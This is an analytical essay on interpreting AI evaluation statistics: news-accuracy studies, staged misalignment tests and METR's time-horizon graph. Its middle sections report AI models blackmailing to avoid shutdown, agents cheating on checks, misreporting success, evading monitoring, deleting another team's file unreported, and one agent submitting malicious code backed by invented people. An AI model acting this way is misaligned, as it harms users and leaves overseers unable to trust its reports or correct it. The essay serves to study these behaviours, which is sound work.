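Public broadcasters were concerned more narrowly with whether chatbots report the news properly. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, describes a test that the EBU coordinated among 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

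The journalists judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions to a broadcaster's reporting. A problem was "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer, which for accuracy meant that it could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team checked the problems its journalists had marked as significant. People can still disagree about what would "materially mislead" a reader, as they could about the standard OpenAI's clinicians used.

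The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The total depends heavily on sourcing.

| Share of answers with a significant problem | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual accuracy, apart from quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini did worst overall but had the fewest serious factual errors. When the broadcasters also counted misquotations, all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of answers. People who want to trace claims to their sources therefore had a reason to avoid the Gemini version tested, but those worried only about false facts had little reason to prefer any of the four.

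Headlines often left out this distinction. *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* described every significant problem as an error, though its text gave the separate figures. The headline was about right by coincidence, because the journalists found at least a minor inaccuracy in 48% of the answers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds* overstated the finding more, because an answer with one bad citation can still get most of the news right.

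The 45% isn't the rate for everyday use either, because the broadcasters asked each assistant to use their material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. The results also depended on the mix of questions. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

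The study also had no human baseline, since nobody graded newspaper articles by the same five criteria. The broadcasters have a stake in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences, and they complain in their report about lost traffic. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favoring one company, but they could still have been strict with all four.

The BBC had run its own similar test a few months earlier. Between that test and the BBC's part of the international study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported the 37% as the result of the whole international study, which made the improvement look much broader than the evidence supported. The second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly, so easier questions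 may explain part of the improvement.

The broadcasters asked AI companies to reduce errors, publish their own results by language and country, and link clearly to original articles. They also wanted more control over how the companies use their work. The EBU (2025) pressed regulators to enforce existing laws and looked for a way to keep running the test. It also started a campaign called Facts In : Facts Out with publishers' trade associations, and FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT* invited other organizations to join.

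These demands are reasonable, but the broadcasters didn't say what rate of significant problems would be acceptable or set a deadline for reaching it, so a company could improve a little and say that it had responded. Meanwhile, Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports a survey in which 10% of respondents worldwide used chatbots for news, up 3 percentage points in a year.

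### NewsGuard's audits and tests of search summaries

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, audits how often chatbots repeat false claims. In its August 2025 audit, which the EBU and BBC cite, chatbots did so nearly twice as often as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero.

The drop in refusals explains part of the rise in false answers. With no refusals, 100 prompts produce 100 answers instead of 69, so the number of false answers would have risen by 45% even if each answer had been as reliable as before. To judge whether chatbots' answers have become less trustworthy, a reader needs the share of answers that were false, which rose by less than the headline rate.

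NewsGuard has also reported combined results for all the chatbots it tested. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends this by saying that the problem is industry-wide and that individual scores would draw undue attention to the worst performer. But that attention can be useful, as it probably was after Gender Shades. A combined rate doesn't single out any company or give users a reason to switch chatbots.

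The broadcasters left out Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, because Google often didn't show one for current news. The British consumer group Which? included them in a test of everyday consumer questions, where they scored 70%. Perplexity scored highest at 71%, while Gemini scored 69% and ChatGPT 64%.

Which? scored answers to the money questions out of 20 on each of five criteria (accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility), then added up the marks. The totals are therefore not accuracy rates, although they look like them. An answer with no false statements could score 70, and one with a dangerous false statement could score 80. The total can help someone choose a tool, but a person about to move their pension needs to know how often the advice is wrong.

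### Why Apple stopped after a few examples

Apple responded to false news summaries on iPhones even though no error rate had been published. In December 2024, its software condensed several BBC notifications into an alert that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC complained. In January 2025, another alert under the BBC's name announced the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played. Apple first promised to label the summaries more clearly, then suspended them for news and entertainment apps later that month.

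The complaints probably caused the suspension. Apple switched off summaries only for the kind of app that the BBC and others had complained about.

A few examples were enough partly because nobody could dispute them. Anyone could compare the alert with the BBC's article without defining a hallucination or choosing a denominator. The false statements also appeared under the name of a news organization that had not made them and could publicize the mistake. The BBC could reasonably object to even one false statement, much as Austin's school district could object to a Waymo passing a school bus.

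Apple also gave up little by stopping the summaries. They were a minor convenience, and iPhone owners could still read the original notifications. A company whose main product is a chatbot would give up much more by refusing all questions about the news.

But the examples couldn't show how common the problem was. If Apple's software had written ten million news summaries, the three known errors might have been the only ones, or there might have been 100,000 more that nobody had reported. The examples also couldn't show whether Apple's summaries were worse than a competitor's, or whether a later version was better. Known errors are likely to involve famous people and large news organizations, because more readers can notice them. A local newspaper might never learn that an alert had attributed a false claim to it.

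The British fact-checking charity Full Fact documented false answers by the chatbot Grok, which in one case misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv. The charity concluded that such examples were not enough and that the public needed a systematic test, which it began to build.

### Tests that newsrooms build

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results of a test in which the charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old information as current or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Some chatbots also changed their answers from day to day, which a test that asks each question once can't detect.

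CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) proposes that newsrooms test AI tools on the tasks they care about most. General scores can mislead an editor about how well a tool does a specific job. When OpenAI released GPT-5, CJR's testers found it slightly better than before at identifying a photo's source, photographer and date, but the investigative group Bellingcat found it significantly worse than an older model at identifying the location shown in a photo.

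Researchers at Northwestern University held a workshop with 23 journalists to plan a shared test. The journalists identified six uses, including summarizing, background research and fact-checking, but found it hard to design tasks that would suit every newsroom. Sharing the test material could also expose confidential documents.

A newsroom can avoid both problems by testing the tool on its own published stories. An editor who wants to automate news alerts could have the tool summarize 100 old articles, including several of the kind that Apple's software got wrong, and ask two reporters to mark any summary that contradicts its article. The newsroom would then have an error rate for the task it wants to automate, and could repeat the test after every update.

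Testing a tool on 100 articles would be enough to reject a bad one. But a tool that made no mistakes on 100 typical articles could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as 3%. At that rate, a newsroom that sends 50 alerts a day would publish a false one about every 16 hours, so an editor should still read each alert before it goes out.

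## Blackmail and cheating rates from staged tests

A newsroom can test a tool on the kind of article it will actually summarize, but measuring how often an AI model would blackmail someone is much harder because a model in ordinary use rarely has both a reason and an opportunity. Researchers therefore use staged tests, where they construct a scenario and watch for a particular behavior. In one that Anthropic built in 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model attempted blackmail 84% of the time. That became one of the best-known statistics about AI, but it measures what the model did in a scenario set at a fictional company, not the chance that Claude will blackmail a user.

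### The blackmail tests

Anthropic published the 84% blackmail rate in May 2025, in the system card for Claude Opus 4. The testers told the model it was an assistant at a company and gave it emails. Some emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and others revealed that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The instructions also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

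In 84% of runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead, even though the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic had deliberately left the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. When the model had more options, it tended to try milder ones, such as emailing pleas to managers.

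In June 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* compared 16 models from several developers. Each model handled email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge, where an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use.

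Claude Opus 4 didn't get worse between May and June. Its rate rose from 84% to 96% because Anthropic had changed the story.

The BBC's headline in May was that an AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed. Fortune's in June was that leading models blackmail at rates of up to 96% when something threatens their goals or existence. Both headlines included a condition, but a reader could take either to mean that a chatbot will probably blackmail someone whenever a company retires it. In Anthropic's tests, the model also had to come across compromising information about the person responsible, be able to email him, and have almost no other way to object.

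### From one scenario to everyday use

A rate from a staged test applies only when the situation in the test arises. To get the frequency in everyday use, someone would have to list every kind of situation in which the behavior could occur, multiply the share of the model's tasks in which each arises by the share of those cases in which the behavior follows, and add up the results. A staged test estimates how often the behavior follows in one situation, but usually nobody knows how often that situation arises.

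Suppose an AI email assistant handles 100 million tasks a month, and one in 10 million resembles Anthropic's test. At a rate of 84%, the assistant would attempt blackmail about eight times a month. If one task in 100,000 resembled the test, it would attempt blackmail 840 times. Suppose also that a milder conflict, such as a manager criticizing the assistant's work, arises in one task in 1,000 and leads to a threat only 0.1% of the time. That would add 100 threats a month, so a common situation with a low rate can matter more than a rare one with a rate of 84%.

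Small changes to a situation can also change the rate a lot. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Each agent could see a shared record of its teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated to pass an automated check, compared with 94% when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. So if a company runs agents in teams, one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat, and a rate measured on agents working alone will underestimate how often they cheat.

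Cheating rates also depend on how cheating is counted. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each attempt. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks, so these passes made up about 15% of all attempts. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards institute, found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST cautioned that its figures showed what its tool detected and weren't "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". When Kouremetis told the models that cheating would mean automatic failure and listed the prohibited behaviors, his measure of their propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

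Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown situations by measuring real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of people using AI agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. The sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce, the lab that did the study, so other users may see different rates. Someone hiring a programmer to supervise such agents can still plan around these rates much more easily than around one from a test set in a fictional office.

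This approach works less well for behavior as rare as blackmail, because even a very large sample might contain no cases. Collecting complaints finds more cases but doesn't show how often they happen. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, but nobody knows how many tasks produced those reports. The site's software rated about 41% of them as involving no real damage.

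### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, has been repeating the mistakes of 1970s research on ape language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace watched hours of video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and realized that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

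They complain that researchers and reporters rely on striking anecdotes. In a famous one from GPT-4's system card, the model deceives a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Critics also object that many studies have no control condition. If a model receives two conflicting instructions and sometimes follows the wrong one, the result sounds alarming when the instructions are about shutting down. As a control, researchers could give the model equally conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it followed the wrong one just as often, the shutdown result would be evidence of confusion more than of self-preservation.

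They object that Anthropic's blackmail test closed off other ways to meet the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They think the results show that models can resort to blackmail, but reveal little about how inclined models are to do so or how common it would be in the real world.

Defenders of staged tests can answer that the tests are meant to find out what is possible before anyone gets hurt. Car crash tests have the same purpose, and they don't measure how often cars crash. This is a good answer to the complaint that the scenario was contrived, but it doesn't justify reading the 84% as a frequency. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously. A company about to give an AI agent access to its staff's email doesn't need to know how often blackmail happens. If it is possible at all, the company has a reason to limit which messages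 the agent can read and to require approval before the agent sends any.

### The incident at the UK institute

A year after that critique, Summerfield's institute caught models deceiving real people. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on a simulated network. To see what the models could do, the institute had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In July 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

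| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported 19 actions, but the number of affected runs is more informative because one agent's sustained effort can produce many actions. Even the 21% for Mythos 5 is hard to interpret. Agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so nine runs may be closer to one event that spread than to nine separate decisions.

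*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) led with the claim that agents had gone "rogue". The agents were still pursuing the task the institute had set them. In some runs, a faulty prompt made it look as if they could complete the task only by going out of bounds, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to complete the task properly.

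The incident partly addresses Summerfield and colleagues' criticism, because nobody had written a story designed to tempt a model into deception. But it doesn't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use, and UK AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

UK AISI stopped the test before it had calculated a rate. An alert about unusual network traffic led staff to one malicious code submission, and they had shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The figure of 10 in 122 came from their later review. The institute had no set number of bad runs at which it would stop a test, and it didn't need one here because a single attack on real people was reason enough. It has since promised tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an agent while it is working.

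### What zero failures can rule out

The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but this can be weak evidence that they are safe. By the rule of three, a behavior that never occurs in *n* independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual standard, the highest rate still compatible with no failures is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives the rule that *p* is about 3/*n*. A newsroom whose tool made no mistakes on 100 articles could therefore still face an error rate of about 3%.

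With no incidents in 44 runs, the 95% upper limit on the misbehavior rate is about 7%, but that counts five different models as one. If the runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and the exact limit for nine runs without an incident is 28%. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have had a 12% chance of getting through nine runs without an incident. To show that a behavior occurs less than once in 10,000 runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs in which it never occurred.

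Each trial must also give the model a real opportunity to misbehave, and the testers must be able to recognize a failure. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports "no confirmed instances" of four models sabotaging safety research, but two of the models often refused to take part in some of the work. A refused task shouldn't count as a clean trial, much as a declined question shouldn't count as a correct answer.

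The opposite result, that a model misbehaved at least once, is just as hard to use without the number of trials. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a separate UK AISI study of five models. A model that cheats once in 1,000 runs has a better than 99% chance of cheating at least once in 5,000, so that headline would be true of almost any model given enough runs. UK AISI used software to search for the cheating and warned that it may have missed some, so its rates are lower bounds.

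### Models that recognize tests

Staged tests can also understate a problem if a model behaves better when it recognizes a test. In one version of the blackmail scenario from *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was being tested. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested.

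Claude may be more dangerous when it isn't being watched, but this comparison doesn't establish that. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote, which it didn't control, so the two groups may have differed in some other way. An experiment that changes what the model is told would be better evidence. Even after the July incident, UK AISI reported that it couldn't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

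Summerfield and colleagues are skeptical of the phrase "evaluation awareness". In the study they criticize, researchers asked models which conversation transcripts came from tests, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to software that can sort indoor photos from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors.

Sorting transcripts is weak evidence of self-knowledge, but for anyone relying on a test score, it matters more whether the model behaves differently when a scenario looks artificial. Its behavior could change without the model being aware of anything. Testers can check by running the same scenario with and without the clues that it is artificial. They can also publish the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, so that readers know how far to trust a low rate of blackmail or cheating.

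### Gray Swan's cheating rates

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work, for instance by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

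The cheating test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models. These are some of their rates, including the highest and the lowest.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
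| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, not a share of scenarios as Faisal called it, since 0.8% of 25 would be a fifth of one scenario. A model with a rate of 20% might cheat every time in five scenarios and never in the other 20, and the buyer could then keep it away from those five kinds of work. Or it might cheat in a fifth of the runs in every scenario, and then none of the 25 kinds of work would be safe. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so buyers can look for such patterns.

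Small gaps in the ranking may not be real. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so luck could explain part of its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, though not its lead over Grok 4.7.

As with the simulated crisis conversations, the rates are better for comparing models than for predicting how they will behave in use. The average gives each scenario equal weight, but a particular company won't encounter them equally often. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, extends the results to higher-stakes settings, which the test didn't measure. Anthropic gave the idea some support in August, when it reported that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. But nobody can convert a 4.1% cheating rate on office chores into a rate for a hospital or a power grid.

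Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and might prefer not to embarrass them. Its co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that companies will compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA (2026). It is too early to tell whether they will. Customers choosing an AI product can compare competing products measured in the same way, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's crisis figures, but they still have to decide what rate is too high.

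### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it published the 84% blackmail rate. It added stricter safeguards because of concerns about weapons, not blackmail. Its policy at the time set thresholds for dangerous capabilities but did not set a blackmail rate above which it would withhold a model.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, attributes the decision to high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what the model had been asked to do. Kanchwala (2026), in *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*, reports that it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorized scope and the other whether it reported its actions honestly.

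OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it scored worse than an older model that OpenAI had already released. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) makes the decision sound like a response to particular misdeeds, but the older model may have done the same things less often. Outsiders would need both models' scores to judge whether the new one was slightly or much worse.

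OpenAI seems to have had some kind of standard before it tested GPT-6.1 Astra. After its agents broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and strengthened its "alignment training and thresholds". By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it also had an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. It is less clear whether the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on had a numerical pass mark, or whether managers judged the results inadequate. The rule for dangerous capabilities was more explicit. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-6 Astra because the model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's written safety policy, according to Fortune (2026).

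A company that sets the pass mark, runs the test and alone sees the score could lower the pass mark for its next model without anyone outside noticing, unless disclosure rules required it to publish all three. In this case, OpenAI's account is believable mainly because its decision meant giving up a product launch.

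## Benchmark scores and METR's time horizon

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, but companies mostly promote new models with scores that measure what the models can do. These scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. A typical score is hard to interpret, because few people know what a model that gets 88% on a science test could do for them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, instead reports how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can complete. Its graph of these times is one of the best-known charts in AI, and people often misread it.

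### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The version METR adopted in January 2026 uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain how METR calculates a single number from a model's results on these tasks.

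METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, usually with about four attempts at each, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It couldn't get a usable time for 29% of the tasks, so it used an expert's value for those. It then runs each model on the tasks several times without human help. Software marks every attempt as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

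Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR therefore fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict a model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time in minutes, *t*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

β measures how much success drops each time task length doubles. For a given β, a more capable model has a higher α. At a success rate of 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β and the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80%, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

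When GPT-5 came out, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two values imply that the curve's slope, β, is about 0.56, which lets readers calculate the predicted success rate for other task lengths.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
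| 8 hours | 26% |

Going by the curve, someone who needs the work to be right 98% of the time would have to keep to tasks of about a minute, but METR says it would need many more tasks to measure horizons at very high success rates.

### Common misreadings

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it, not how long a model can work unaided. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) states plainly that the figure does not measure continuous runtime.

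The time horizon also doesn't cover all jobs. The AI critic Gary Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that people on social media had applied the result to tasks in general, which METR had not done. In a January 2026 METR note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors reported that METR had found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The note also put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes.

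The human times also come from people who are new to the project. METR once compared its contractors with its own engineers on problems from METR's code, and the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A task METR lists as five hours could therefore take an experienced employee between 17 minutes and an hour.

A 50% success rate is easy to mistake for reliability. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* states the 50% condition correctly but summarizes the chart as the length of work that AI "can complete reliably". On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a model therefore helps less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same model on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each run had been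 independent. A model with a two-hour horizon may be dependable at one kind of two-hour job and useless at another, and a buyer can't tell which from the horizon.

A 50% success rate saves work only if the results are quick enough to check. Suppose a job takes a person four hours and checking the model's attempt takes 30 minutes. Trying the model first takes 2.5 hours of the person's time on average, because they always spend 30 minutes checking and still have to do the job themselves half the time. If checking takes three hours, the average rises to five hours, an hour more than doing the job without the model.

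Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so these measures can't show how much better one model is than another. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis supports this. Tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

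### How uncertain the estimates are

METR's intervals have become so wide that a single estimate can be misleading.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
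| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

*This is the most misunderstood graph in AI* (Huckins, 2026) gave MIT Technology Review's readers both the estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon, about five hours, and the range, two to 20 hours. METR's note was just as cautious and left open whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

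The intervals widened because the best models had started to solve most of METR's tasks. A test can't locate the point where a model fails half the time if few of its tasks are that hard. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR (2026) published all three estimates in the table and considered none of them robust. The estimates varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on the scoring rule, so a reporter who printed only one would have given readers a false sense of precision.

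METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026, after METR had added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while a 3.6-month one multiplies it by 10. Faisal's headline gives no success rate, so readers could assume that the models nearly always finish.

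The models did worse when the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because software can check the answers, but nobody can automatically check whether a research idea is good.

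### Whether the trend survives its critics

The harshest criticism comes from Witkin, who argues in *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer, that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions. He objects that METR's tasks are too tidy, with automatic scoring, no other people to deal with and little penalty for a single mistake. METR had rated its original tasks for messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half.

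Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR recruited people mostly through its staff's professional network and had roughly three successful attempts per task in the main set. It paid them by the hour, so slower workers could earn more, although there were bonuses for speed. On some short tasks, they also spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. He concludes that the measured times are too long, which makes the models look more capable than they are.

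METR's defenders reply that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. If METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans were all ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, AI would reach any given horizon about two years later than the graph suggests.

Witkin answers that the error probably isn't the same for every task. An expert can't do a one-minute task much faster than a newcomer, but might do a newcomer's five-hour task in one hour. Suppose that METR's horizons rose from one minute to five hours, but the five-hour tasks really take an expert one hour. The true increase would be 60-fold instead of 300-fold, and a doubling time of seven months would become almost ten. So if Witkin is right, progress could be noticeably slower than METR estimated, but the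 error would have to be much larger for the trend to disappear.

ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis published in late November, supports this. It added the uncertainty in the human times, which Witkin had complained was missing from METR's calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could change an individual horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried and failed made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, so not all of METR's errors overstate the models' abilities. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time.

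The recent acceleration is less certain than the long-run trend, because METR estimated how long most of its longer tasks take instead of timing people doing them. METR raises this concern in its own note. Witkin is right that nobody should plan around a particular horizon, but he goes too far in dismissing the whole graph. The graph is good evidence that models have improved quickly at software tasks with checkable answers, and it shows this in a unit that people outside the field can understand.

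### Who used the graph, and for what

Forecasters have made the most direct use of the time horizon. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Weeks later, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast had been much too low, though she didn't take METR's exact figure literally. This was a reasonable use of the measure because she was predicting the same quantity that METR estimates and could be proved wrong. By November, the reported horizon of a work week was close to the top of her range.

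Others have used the graph to argue about policy. Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. The graph can support one premise of the case for a slowdown, that capabilities are growing fast, but it can't show that the growth is dangerous or that a slowdown would help.

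Forecasts such as *AI 2027* extend the trend to AI doing AI research by itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with figures from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The comparison used extrapolations from another capability index, not horizons that METR had measured. Some of the work that staff give to AI may also be impossible for anyone to do.

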